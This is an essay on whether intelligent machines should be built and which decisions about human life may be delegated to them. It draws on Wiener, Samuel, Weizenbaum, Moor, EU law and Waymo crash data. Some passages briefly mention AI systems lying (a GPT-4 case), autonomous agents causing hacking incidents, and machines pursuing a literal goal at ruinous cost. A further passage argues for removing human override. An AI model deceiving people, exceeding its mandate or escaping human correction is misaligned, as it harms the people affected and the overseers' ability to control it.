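# Whether intelligent machines should be built, and what AI researchers answer for when machines decide about human life

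## The questions and where they come from

Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone should build machines as intelligent as people, or more intelligent. The dispute also covers which decisions about human life such machines may make, and what their builders are responsible for when something goes wrong. Much of the debate is repetitive because people confuse these questions with one another, and answering one settles less about the others than it seems to.

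### Three questions

One question is whether people may build intelligent machines at all. An *intelligent machine* is a computer system that does work across many fields that requires intelligence when people do it. A *superintelligence* is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Someone can welcome intelligent machines and still oppose anyone building a superintelligence, so the question has to be answered separately for each.

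One question is which decisions people may hand over to machines. *Delegation* means giving a machine the power to decide, rather than asking it for information or advice. A doctor who asks a program for a diagnosis and then chooses the treatment has not delegated the decision, while a hospital that lets the program assign its last intensive-care bed has delegated a major one.

And who answers for the results? That question comes up whether or not building the machine was a good idea.

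It is consistent to say yes to building and no to delegating. Suppose a program predicts better than any parole board which prisoners will commit another crime. Someone could think it fine to build the program and fine to consult it, and still hold that only a person may keep another person locked up, because the prisoner has a claim to a decision from somebody who can answer for it. The view about building concerns what may exist, and the view about delegating concerns who may hold authority. People draw the same line among themselves all the time: a country can train brilliant economists without letting them set the taxes. (Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, granted in 1976 that artificial intelligence might be possible and denied that computers should ever make important decisions.)

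A person could also, without contradiction, want a ban on superintelligence and be content to leave some life-and-death decisions to simple machines. An implanted defibrillator, for example, has hardly any intelligence, but almost nobody objects to it deciding within seconds, without human approval, whether to shock a failing heart.

The questions are not fully separate. If a machine could take decisions that nobody gave it, then permission to build it would in effect be permission for it to take those decisions. *TASRA* (2023), an analysis of society-wide risks from AI, traces this worry back through I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Advice can also become delegation without anyone choosing it, as when a person approves every recommendation because there is no time to check any of them.

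### Butler, Wiener and Samuel

On 13 June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. The article applied Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. Butler wrote that machines descend from one another, as the watch does from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that their usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays among animals. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which he thought would one day be to them what intellect is to us. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would probably treat us well, since they would need us to breed and repair them.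 Butler proposed destroying every machine immediately, and argued that if readers objected that this was impossible, their objection would prove that human servitude had already begun.

The letter is partly a joke, and Butler mostly just asserts that machines will eventually be supreme. But he noticed that nobody in his story decides to hand over power. Each improvement is useful to whoever makes it, and together the improvements transfer power to the machines.

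Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up Butler's worry in a lecture of December 1959. The journal *Science* printed it as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener's target was the common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine which nobody put into it, so that people can always step in and change its course. He thought this was false already, and his main example was checkers. IBM had a program that scored each possible move with something like a weighted sum,

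$$V = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n,$$

where each $f$ measures a feature of the play (pieces gained or lost, say, or their mobility) and each $w$ sets how much that feature counts. The program played the move with the highest score. That much is rigid. But the program could also pause, go back over the record of earlier games, work out which weights went with winning, and carry on with the new ones. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

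The programmer in this story wrote the rule for adjusting the weights but didn't choose the weights. He could in principle find out why the program chooses one move over another, but this may take longer than the game, and criticism is of little use after the machine has finished. An off switch doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are.

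Wiener expected machines to do what people asked for, even when that wasn't what they wanted. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as the company's payment after his son dies in the factory. Similarly, if the rules for victory in a war game leave out national survival, a machine that learns from the game may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Wiener wrote that if people start a machine too fast to interrupt, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

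Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) treat that sentence as an early statement of the problem named in their title, *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. *Alignment* means making a machine pursue the goals its makers or users intend, though researchers do not agree on the definition. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, requires that a system's objectives match human values. This is much stricter, since a machine that does exactly what a murderer intends satisfies the first definition. Gabriel and Ghazavi also point out that most technical discussion imagines one person with one machine, which leaves open whose intentions should count when a machine serves a whole society.

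Wiener also drew an argument from slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and Wiener thought nobody could have both in full. His argument was about whether slavery works, and he set aside its cruelty. In another 1960 text, which *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes, he did not suppose that people would feel "any moral responsibility for the welfare of the machine". That amounts to assuming that machines lack *moral status*, which a being has if its interests count morally for its own sake. If a machine did have moral status, its builders could wrong the machine as well as people.

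Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces with some cuts. Except in rare malfunctions, he argued, nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who denies this must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and human action is as mechanical as the machine's.

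The second half of that dilemma is too weak for Samuel's argument. Many philosophers think that human actions have physical causes and that people still have intentions. Genes and upbringing shape every adult, but nobody concludes that an adult's intentions are really their parents', so the origin of an intention doesn't by itself determine whose it is. Still, Samuel was surely right that his own program didn't want anything and had "intentions" only as a figure of speech.

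Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field no threat to man and wrote that some perplexing problems "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". He thus supported building intelligent machines and delegating at least some problems to them. Nearly two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952. He faulted it for underrating what computers would come to do, and he judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". That verdict is fair enough for the computers of 1981, but it is poor evidence about machines that nobody had built yet.

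### What the exchange implies about responsibility

Wiener and Samuel could have agreed on every fact about the checkers program. Samuel wrote the features and the learning rule, and the games produced the weights. He regarded the weights as indirectly his own intentions, while Wiener regarded them as no longer under the designer's effective control. Both views can be true, because Samuel's was about where the weights originated and Wiener's was about foresight and control.

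On Samuel's account, somebody can always be held responsible, because the only intentions in the system belong to people. But people are ordinarily blamed for what they could have foreseen and prevented, and Wiener thought learning machines would make both harder. If he was right, either people are less to blame, or the blame moves back to the moment when somebody chose to start a machine he didn't understand.

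Wiener favoured studying and making intelligent machines, but he was alarmed by some of the things people meant to hand to them. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he suggested that people often want a machine between themselves and a terrible decision for the same reason that firing squads get a few blank cartridges among the live ones, so that each person can think he wasn't responsible. He expected the official who starts an atomic war to soothe his conscience this way. He thought that whoever sets up a goal-seeking machine must do the hard thinking in advance, because there may be no chance to correct it later. He still firmly supported research, because he believed that setting fixed limits on curiosity stultifies human intelligence.

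The same disagreement continues over current systems. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) examines a lie by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and how the model could do something that nobody had expressly put in the input. The paper offers a thought experiment about a factory that makes nothing until somebody presses a button. It seems reasonable to hold that person responsible for the product, but this is less clear if the machines adapt along the way and make something different. Pressing the button was a cause of the outcome, but whether it was also a fault depends on what the person knew, and the thought experiment alone can't settle that.

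"Responsible" has at least three meanings in this debate. Suppose an ambulance service's dispatch program learns to put off distant calls because doing so improves the average response time, and a patient on a remote farm dies. *Causal responsibility* belongs to anything that contributed to the death: the program, the engineers who chose the average as the target, the manager who bought the program, even the bad road. *Moral responsibility* belongs to whoever deserves blame. The engineers might deserve it if they saw the pattern in testing, and the manager might if she ignored a warning, but perhaps nobody does. *Legal responsibility* belongs to whoever a court or a statute makes liable, and the law can make the ambulance service pay without finding that anyone there did wrong. Samuel's reply mostly establishes causal responsibility. Moving from that to blame requires a further argument,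 which he seems to have left out because he thought the step was obvious.

People can be blamed for what has happened, and they also have duties about what may happen next. An engineer who joined the ambulance service the week after the death is not to blame for it but has a duty to fix the program. Wiener ended his 1960 article with duties about the future. He wrote that a scientist sees only a small part of a process that runs for generations, but must still use all his imagination to examine where the new powers lead, without assuming that the fastest use of them is the best. These duties arguably matter more when blame will be hard to place afterwards, because care beforehand is then most of the protection anyone has.

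### What systems can do in late 2026

Wiener's example was a machine that played checkers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now measures systems by their "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a system completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time of this figure since 2024 at 89 days, though its older set of tasks had given 109. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated this work on 20 November with longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but judgment lags behind coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models did worse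 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the time horizon for 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that real research tasks are messier than benchmarks and that systems' time horizons on them are far shorter.

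AI systems also help to build their successors. On 5 November METR published an 11-week review of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the models' scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of a capabilities index by the research group Epoch AI. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and human researchers remain in control of the work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range for the true speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, so outsiders have to take a good part of this on trust.

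Intelligent machines, meaning systems that do such work across many fields, already exist, while superintelligence is still hypothetical. People have given these systems enough freedom to act that autonomous agents caused several high-profile hacking incidents this year. The companies now argue in public about whether to slow down. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump did not. The systems' weakness at judgment bears most directly on whether to delegate decisions to them. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind the recent gains in coding and mathematics, works best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check whether a prisoner should go free or which patient should get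 the bed.

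## The argument that some decisions must never be given to a machine

Joseph Weizenbaum thought that people should not let a computer decide, even if it could check those answers and they turned out right nearly every time. He argued this in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), ten years after he published ELIZA. The program's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what the user typed into a question. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg reports in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that Weizenbaum wrote the book because people responded to one of his programs as if it were an empathic companion.

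### Weizenbaum's argument

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can put a limit on how intelligent a computer might become.
2. A computer learns from its own experience of the world, and this experience has to differ from that of a human being. (Weizenbaum calls this learning "socialization".)
3. Its intelligence will therefore always be alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs.
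4. When it decides in those affairs it decides on alien grounds, and nobody should accept such grounds, even where the answer is correct.
5. So people ought not to give it those decisions. Weizenbaum's examples are the decisions of judges and psychiatrists.

Reviewers often reported that Weizenbaum denied machines could be intelligent, which contradicts the first step of his argument. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in a draft review that one of the book's main points was that computers can't be made to reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied by quoting page 210 of the book, where he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He had also written that it would be wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers can't do something.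 In the version of the review that Physics Today printed in January 1977, McCarthy grants that Weizenbaum sets no limit on the problems computers may solve "except when understanding humans is required".

Weizenbaum was partly to blame for the confusion. In the book he wrote that a computer's intelligence must be alien to "any and all authentic human concerns", but in his reply to McCarthy he claimed this only for "a certain range of human affairs". Only the narrower claim is worth testing. The broad one is hard to believe, because staying alive is an authentic human concern and an implanted defibrillator serves it well.

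Weizenbaum also distinguished deciding from choosing. The Social Science Research Council's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes deciding as a computation, which someone can eventually program, and choosing as a product of judgment, which can include emotions and other non-mathematical factors. A program that ranks patients by their chance of survival decides who gets the last intensive-care bed. A doctor who reads the ranking but gives the bed to the second patient, because his children are an hour away and want to say goodbye, has chosen. The patient ranked first might reasonably call this choice an outrage. Under this distinction, a machine leaves out judgment, but we still have to ask whether a given decision ought to leave it out.

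The hard step in the argument is from "alien" to "unacceptable". In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, supplied a moral premise for it from page 266 of Weizenbaum's book: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The argument is then that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever nobody can put into language, so it is wrong to use them in human affairs. Buchanan doubted the moral premise. An election treats every voter as an anonymous unit, and we want it to. Weizenbaum could limit the premise to decisions that claim to judge or treat a particular person, which would exclude elections but still cover the work of judges and psychiatrists. I doubt he would have minded, but the argument would then apply to far fewer decisions than the slogan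 suggests.

Benjamin Kuipers (1976) thought the argument needed no moral premise. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, written at MIT's AI laboratory, he expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer. Social scientists can say how much culture a client must share with a psychiatrist or a judge, and Kuipers concluded that a computer would be unsuitable for these roles on technical grounds. If he was right, the objection weakens as the gulf narrows. Training language models on a vast amount of human writing has surely narrowed it since then, at least for the parts of culture that people write down.

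Lederberg found one "persuasive kernel" in the book, and this answer is less effective against it. He thought that compassion and judgment rest on knowledge of the world that takes a lifetime of being human to acquire, including the experience of shared love. Someone who has read every memoir of bereavement may still not know what a widow means when she calls the house loud. It is an open question how often a judge needs such knowledge and how many human judges have it.

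### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy pointed out that if nobody should do a task, computers shouldn't do it either. Weizenbaum agreed at once, and the point rules out many bad examples. A computer shouldn't run a torture chamber, but only because nobody should, so the case gives no special reason to object to computers. Weizenbaum's argument needs tasks that people may do but machines should not. Psychotherapy is a relevant example because both men thought that people should sometimes practise it.

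McCarthy couldn't see what objection remained to therapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient and even to the surgeon. He feared that therapy from a computer would necessarily lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. He granted that surgeons have to keep a psychological distance while operating, and that most of us take a clinical attitude to other people in many situations. But he thought that the surgeon should keep some perception of the patient as a whole person, and that nobody should ever push the patient into seeing himself as a thing.

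Two days later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) objected that lobotomy doesn't cure anyone if it destroys essential parts of the personality. He had no computer therapist to recommend and thought that work on one was premature until people understood mental processes better. He wanted to debate whether it would be immoral even to try, given the usual medical precautions for testing effectiveness and side effects.

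I think McCarthy has the stronger argument, because Weizenbaum's reply turns a moral objection into a medical one. Researchers can test whether therapy by computer damages how patients see themselves. Lederberg had already asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them found the dialogue useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. He also asked whether anyone could show that such therapy works, and thought it might help in the way that reading a book does. Weizenbaum wrote that the harmful self-image follows "necessarily", but he gave no evidence of this. If careful trials found that patients kept their self-respect, he would have to drop the objection or say that the treatment wronged them anyway, and he doesn't explain in the reply how it would.

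McCarthy also objected to the claim that different experience makes a mind alien. People who are deaf and blind, he wrote, overcome their handicaps and develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. This shows that a mind can reach a shared understanding through very different senses, but it is weak evidence about computers. Deaf-blind people have human bodies and grow up among families who feed and comfort them, so they share most of what Weizenbaum thought a machine must lack. Still, the example gives Weizenbaum reason to explain which differences in experience matter and how large they must be to make a mind alien.

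### How to judge a machine's competence

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought that both sides were speculating about something they could investigate. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) begins with the objection that computers don't make decisions at all. In a narrow sense, deciding is just selecting a course of action, as when you pick a card for a magician. In a broad sense, it also includes what leads up to the selection, such as finding the options and comparing them. A skeptic might grant that computers decide, but only in the sense that a tossed coin does.

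Moor replied with the example of Samuel's checkers program. A complete search of the game would take about $10^{21}$ centuries, so the program has to compare positions a few moves ahead, which Moor called a model example of deciding in the broad sense. He didn't think deciding required consciousness, because drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

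Moor thought that people confuse the power to decide with the ability to decide when they object that a computer's users are the ones who really decide. Many Americans may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. That person still decides, even though voters use a president for this purpose. People can give a computer power in the same way. Either power or ability can exist without the other, and the obvious danger is a computer with the power to decide and little ability.

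Moor held that how well computers can perform is an empirical question for each kind of task, and that for most kinds nobody in 1979 knew whether they would ever match people. He criticized Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had predicted in 1958 that computers would handle the whole range of human problems "in the visible future", and also the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. The program DENDRAL could work out the structure of certain families of molecules as well as the best chemists, but it performed like a novice or worse in most of the rest of chemistry, so its results don't support a general conclusion about computers.

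*Competence*, in Moor's sense, is the demonstrated ability to decide at a given level. When the standards for a decision are clear, the main evidence of competence is a record of decisions, and as the standards get fuzzier, justifications matter more. Standards are clear when we can sort every decision, or series of decisions, into correct and incorrect. A bet on a horse wins or loses, so if a gambler keeps winning, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Standards are fuzzy when we can't sort decisions this way. We can't count how many of a professor's grades were correct, for example, but we can ask her to justify each one.

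Moor's example of a computer deciding under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics for hospital patients with bacterial infections. It had over 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or action. The program asked about laboratory results, allergies, the kidneys and liver, and the site of the infection, and then recommended a drug, often before anyone had positively identified the bacteria. A physician could ask why it had asked for certain information or how it had reached its conclusion, and it used its rules to answer. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its advice acceptable in 75% of cases.

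That figure is less informative than it looks. The experts sometimes disagreed among themselves about the right therapy, so the remaining 25% were not all mistakes, and Moor reports the figure without saying how often the experts would have accepted one another's advice. MYCIN also had no power, in Moor's terms, because the physician still wrote the prescription. But the example does show how a machine could earn trust when its decisions can't be clearly marked right or wrong.

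Moor added that examining a computer's internal workings can help but isn't essential, since good enough performance justifies trust, as it does with people. This seems too quick when the evidence consists of the computer's justifications. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules that produced its advice, so a bad rule would show up in them. If a program learns to make decisions in one way and composes its explanations in another, the explanations can be excellent while the decisions rest on something else, as also happens with people. Then somebody has to examine the program's workings, or test whether its decisions change when the stated reasons do.

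Moor was at least as worried about people who trust computers too easily. A company spokesman might announce that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when all it did was list the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. He thought "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence at that decision.

### Three maxims and one prohibition

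A computer might be the wrong one to make a decision even if it is competent. Moor considered three rules that people might propose for such cases, called them "dubious maxims," and gave a counterexample to each.

The first is that computers should never make a decision that people want to make themselves. A computer that competently told you which shoe to put on first would only make your life worse. But if people enjoyed making certain medical decisions, and a computer could save many lives by making those decisions far better, Moor thought there would be a powerful moral argument for letting the computer decide. It is hard to disagree, at least when the people who enjoy making the decisions are not the patients.

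Moor argues against a rule that computers should never do what people do more competently. His counterexample is work so boring or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of quality, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights.

Moor found the remaining maxim, that computers should never make decisions people can't override, the most reasonable of the three. To challenge it, he imagined a world in which human drivers kill tens of thousands of people in accidents, computer drivers kill far fewer, and the accident rate soars whenever people override the computer. He concluded that there would be a persuasive case for removing the override in that world.

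I think the driving case shows something narrower than Moor took it to show. Passengers would override mostly when the road already looked dangerous, so overridden journeys could have more accidents even if overriding helped. To justify locking the controls, we would need to know what would have happened on the same journeys without the override. Even if we knew that passengers made things worse, that would be a reason to stop a passenger from grabbing the wheel at 70 miles an hour, but not to stop a legislature from taking the system off the road next year. Moor says that people have a "continuing responsibility" to ask whether a computer is competent and why it is better to use one, and there would be little point in asking if nobody could act on the answer. So the maxim holds if it is about society as a whole rather than each passenger.

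Moor proposed to judge each use of a computer by whether it serves our values better than the alternative. His only absolute prohibition was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. His examples of these values were human life and happiness, less suffering and the search for truth. We use them to judge every other decision, and by definition there are no further values by which to judge them. Since we want computers to work for our ends, we should not let them change those ends, for example by promoting the welfare of computers at the expense of people.

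This fits Moor's account of competence better than it might seem to, because a record of correct decisions requires a standard, and no standard remains at the level of basic values. It also protects the prohibition from the objection he used against the maxims, which was that breaking each one sometimes has better consequences. Here "better" means better by our present values, and a computer that replaced those values would usually make things worse by that measure. A slaveholding society could have used the same reasoning to forbid a wiser machine from correcting it. Moor could reply that the machine may argue against slavery as long as people decide. I find this reply acceptable, though it would have done little for the slaves if people had rejected the argument.

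### Does Moor answer Weizenbaum?

Moor answered the claim about competence. On the claim about grounds, he complained that Weizenbaum never made clear what he meant by "bases". If Weizenbaum meant the computer's internal workings, Moor thought what mattered was whether they reliably produce good decisions. A computer that surpasses people will very likely work differently from them. If Weizenbaum meant the justifications a computer could give, these might be outstanding, and might even include a superb philosophical theory of justice. Moor thought this might never happen, but it is conceivable, and that is enough to refute "always and necessarily".

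Moor also thought that Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. An informed outsider can decide well, as a visiting physician can treat people whose customs he doesn't share. Similarly, a computer may be very competent at decisions about bacterial infections without ever having one. The infection example favors Moor, however, because bacteria respond to a drug in the same way whoever prescribes it. Judging whether a defendant's silence in court shows shame or contempt is much closer to what Weizenbaum had in mind.

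"Bases" could also mean something that Moor's tests can't detect. If a man's secretary writes a perfect letter of apology and sends it without telling him, the woman he insulted has the right words but has not received an apology. Improving the letter would not help, because the apology she is owed has to come from him. Perhaps a convicted person is likewise owed a judgment from someone who could have done wrong himself and for whom the reasons in the judgment mean something. Moor tests a decision maker by its record and its justifications, which can show how good its judgments are but not whether they come from such a person.

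On this reading, whether Weizenbaum is right depends on which decisions resemble apologies. Diagnosis doesn't, since a patient with meningitis wants the right antibiotic and has no complaint if a machine chose it. Criminal sentencing plausibly does, in part, because a sentence condemns somebody on behalf of a community. Psychotherapy is harder to place because some patients want their panic attacks to stop and others want someone to know them. This view is narrower than Weizenbaum's, but good results in a trial would not refute it, as they would his worry about self-image.

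### The right to a human decision

A version of this idea is already law in the European Union. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorized by law, and explicit consent. The word "solely" seems to leave a large loophole, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023 by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

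The reasons for such a right go back at least to Weizenbaum. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes his 1972 warning that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves people no basis for challenging it. This is a good reason to want somebody to complain to, but not yet a reason for a person to make the original decision.

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, goes further in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He appeals to individual justice, the idea that a decision maker should assess each case without generalizing from others. A statistical system can only generalize, so if it has learned that people with unstable addresses tend to miss court dates, it will count a change of address against a woman who moved to escape a violent husband, unless somebody recorded why people move. A human judge can hear the reason and see that it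 matters, even if she has never seen such a case.

The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a defence closer to the apology case in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, anyone who judges others should be open to being judged. However accurate a machine is, it can't stand trial as a human judge one day might.

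Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to a human decision, though the title of his article, *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), sometimes gets him listed among its defenders. He considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, people's interests in taking part and hearing reasons, the demand that the state treat them as individuals, and harms to third parties. He finds that none of these supports a general right. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Roughly, a forecast is calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 people it rates 30% likely to reoffend do reoffend.

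Huq's skepticism weakens Binns's argument, because human judges generalize too. A judge who reads remorse in a defendant's face relies on the other faces she has seen, and she may be worse at it than she believes. People are sometimes better at noticing that a case falls outside the generalization, but this is partly a skill that a better machine might acquire. The role-reversal argument avoids this objection but has a different problem, since few judges run any real risk of being sentenced for burglary. Huq's alternative also covers less than it seems to, because calibration is a property of forecasts, and no later event shows whether a year in prison was what somebody deserved.

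### A sentencing decision

Consider a man of 22 who has pleaded guilty to burgling a neighbour's house. The court can send him to prison for a year or put him on probation. A program scores each sentence from 0 to 10 on three values and takes a weighted sum, as Samuel's program did with moves. The numbers here are invented:

| Sentence | Public safety | Proportion to the offence | Rehabilitation | Total with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
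|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Probation | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

Weizenbaum's test requires a human judge to pass sentence, even if the program would have done it better, because judging a person is one of the human affairs in which a machine's grounds are alien. Buchanan noted that this view, pushed to extremes, ranks the worst human decision maker above the best program ever written. If the local judge is lazy and harsh, the burglar may spend a year in prison that a machine would have spared him, and he may not think being sentenced by a fellow human was worth the extra year.

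To apply Moor's test, we have to split the decision into parts. The safety score depends on a forecast of whether the man will reoffend. That forecast has a fairly clear standard, so we should ask for the program's record, though the record will have gaps because nobody can observe what prisoners would have done on probation. Proportion to the offence has a fuzzy standard, so we should ask for justifications and have experienced judges examine them. Even if the program does well on everything, it still needs the weights, and they determine the outcome. If proportion keeps its weight of 0.3, prison comes out ahead once the weight on public safety exceeds about 0.43.

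Moor forbids computers to set priorities among basic values, but the law often doesn't set them either. English law requires courts to have regard to five purposes of sentencing, including punishment, the reform of offenders and the protection of the public, and it doesn't rank them. The makers of a sentencing program could have it learn how to weight these purposes from past sentences. Samuel's checkers program also became competent by learning its weights, and Moor admired it for this. But a game of checkers ends in a win or a loss, and the weights were only a means to winning. A sentence has no such result, so the weights in a sentencing program are the priorities themselves, and a program that learned them would break Moor's prohibition.

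Moor thought that his prohibition would "not limit computer decision making very much", because people rarely change their basic values. He was right that they rarely change them, but people have never fully ranked these values, and hard cases force them to do some of the ranking on the spot. A hospital, for example, has to rank its values when it decides whether its last bed goes to the patient most likely to survive or to the one who will die soonest without it. So the prohibition, read strictly, bars computers from making a large share of the important decisions in courts and hospitals.

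The prohibition can still work if people treat it as a rule about who has the final say over the weights. A legislature could set a range for each weight and let the program decide only when every weighting within those ranges gives the same sentence. When the sentence depends on the weighting, as it does for the burglar, the case would go to a judge, who would have to say which value she put first and why. The program would then handle mostly easy cases. Weizenbaum would object even to those, but his position is hard to maintain for the easiest ones. In many places a camera detects a speeding car and a computer issues a fixed fine, and few drivers feel they were owed a human judgment, provided they can appeal to a person if they think the camera was wrong.

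## How well machines decide when lives depend on it

The strongest argument for letting machines decide is that a machine that makes fewer mistakes kills fewer people. Suppose driverless cars injure people a fifth as often as human drivers do. Then anyone who insists on a human driver accepts four extra injuries for every one a driverless car would cause, and has to show that having a human decide is worth that harm. Weizenbaum's worry that machines decide on grounds alien to humans has little force here, because pedestrians don't care much about how a car decides to brake.

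Even if a machine does well on average, the argument holds only if it errs less than whoever would otherwise have decided, and keeps that advantage once people work alongside it. Moor's test of competence requires a record of decisions, and machines now have a long one in driving.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the most data. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, which works out at about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

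To build the human baseline, Waymo's researchers used police crash records and mileage from the counties where the cars operate. They excluded freeways, counted only passenger vehicles, and gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to compensate. This correction relies on a national estimate that may not fit each city, but leaving it out changes the result little. The human injury rate would then be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

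A company's report on its own product deserves some suspicion, so an independent study is useful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and years. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Driverless-car companies have had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, while the human data covered 222 billion miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall, and its injury-crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure. The overall result varied a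 lot by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The mileage figures still came from Waymo. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. The evidence for trusting Waymo's cars is therefore much stronger than the evidence for trusting driverless cars in general.

Part of the safety benefit may come from empty cars rather than better driving. Jang (2026), in the single-author preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes happened with nobody in the driverless car. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes Jang compared and in 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Removing the driver from a taxi between customers protects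 the driver, but it doesn't mean the machine made better decisions. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an inflated airbag are also down 82%. That makes it unlikely that empty seats explain most of the result.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. For delegation, the relevant comparison is with the person who would otherwise have driven. A Waymo replaces a drunk driver if its passenger would have driven home drunk, but a sober professional if the passenger would have taken a taxi. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims over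 25 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

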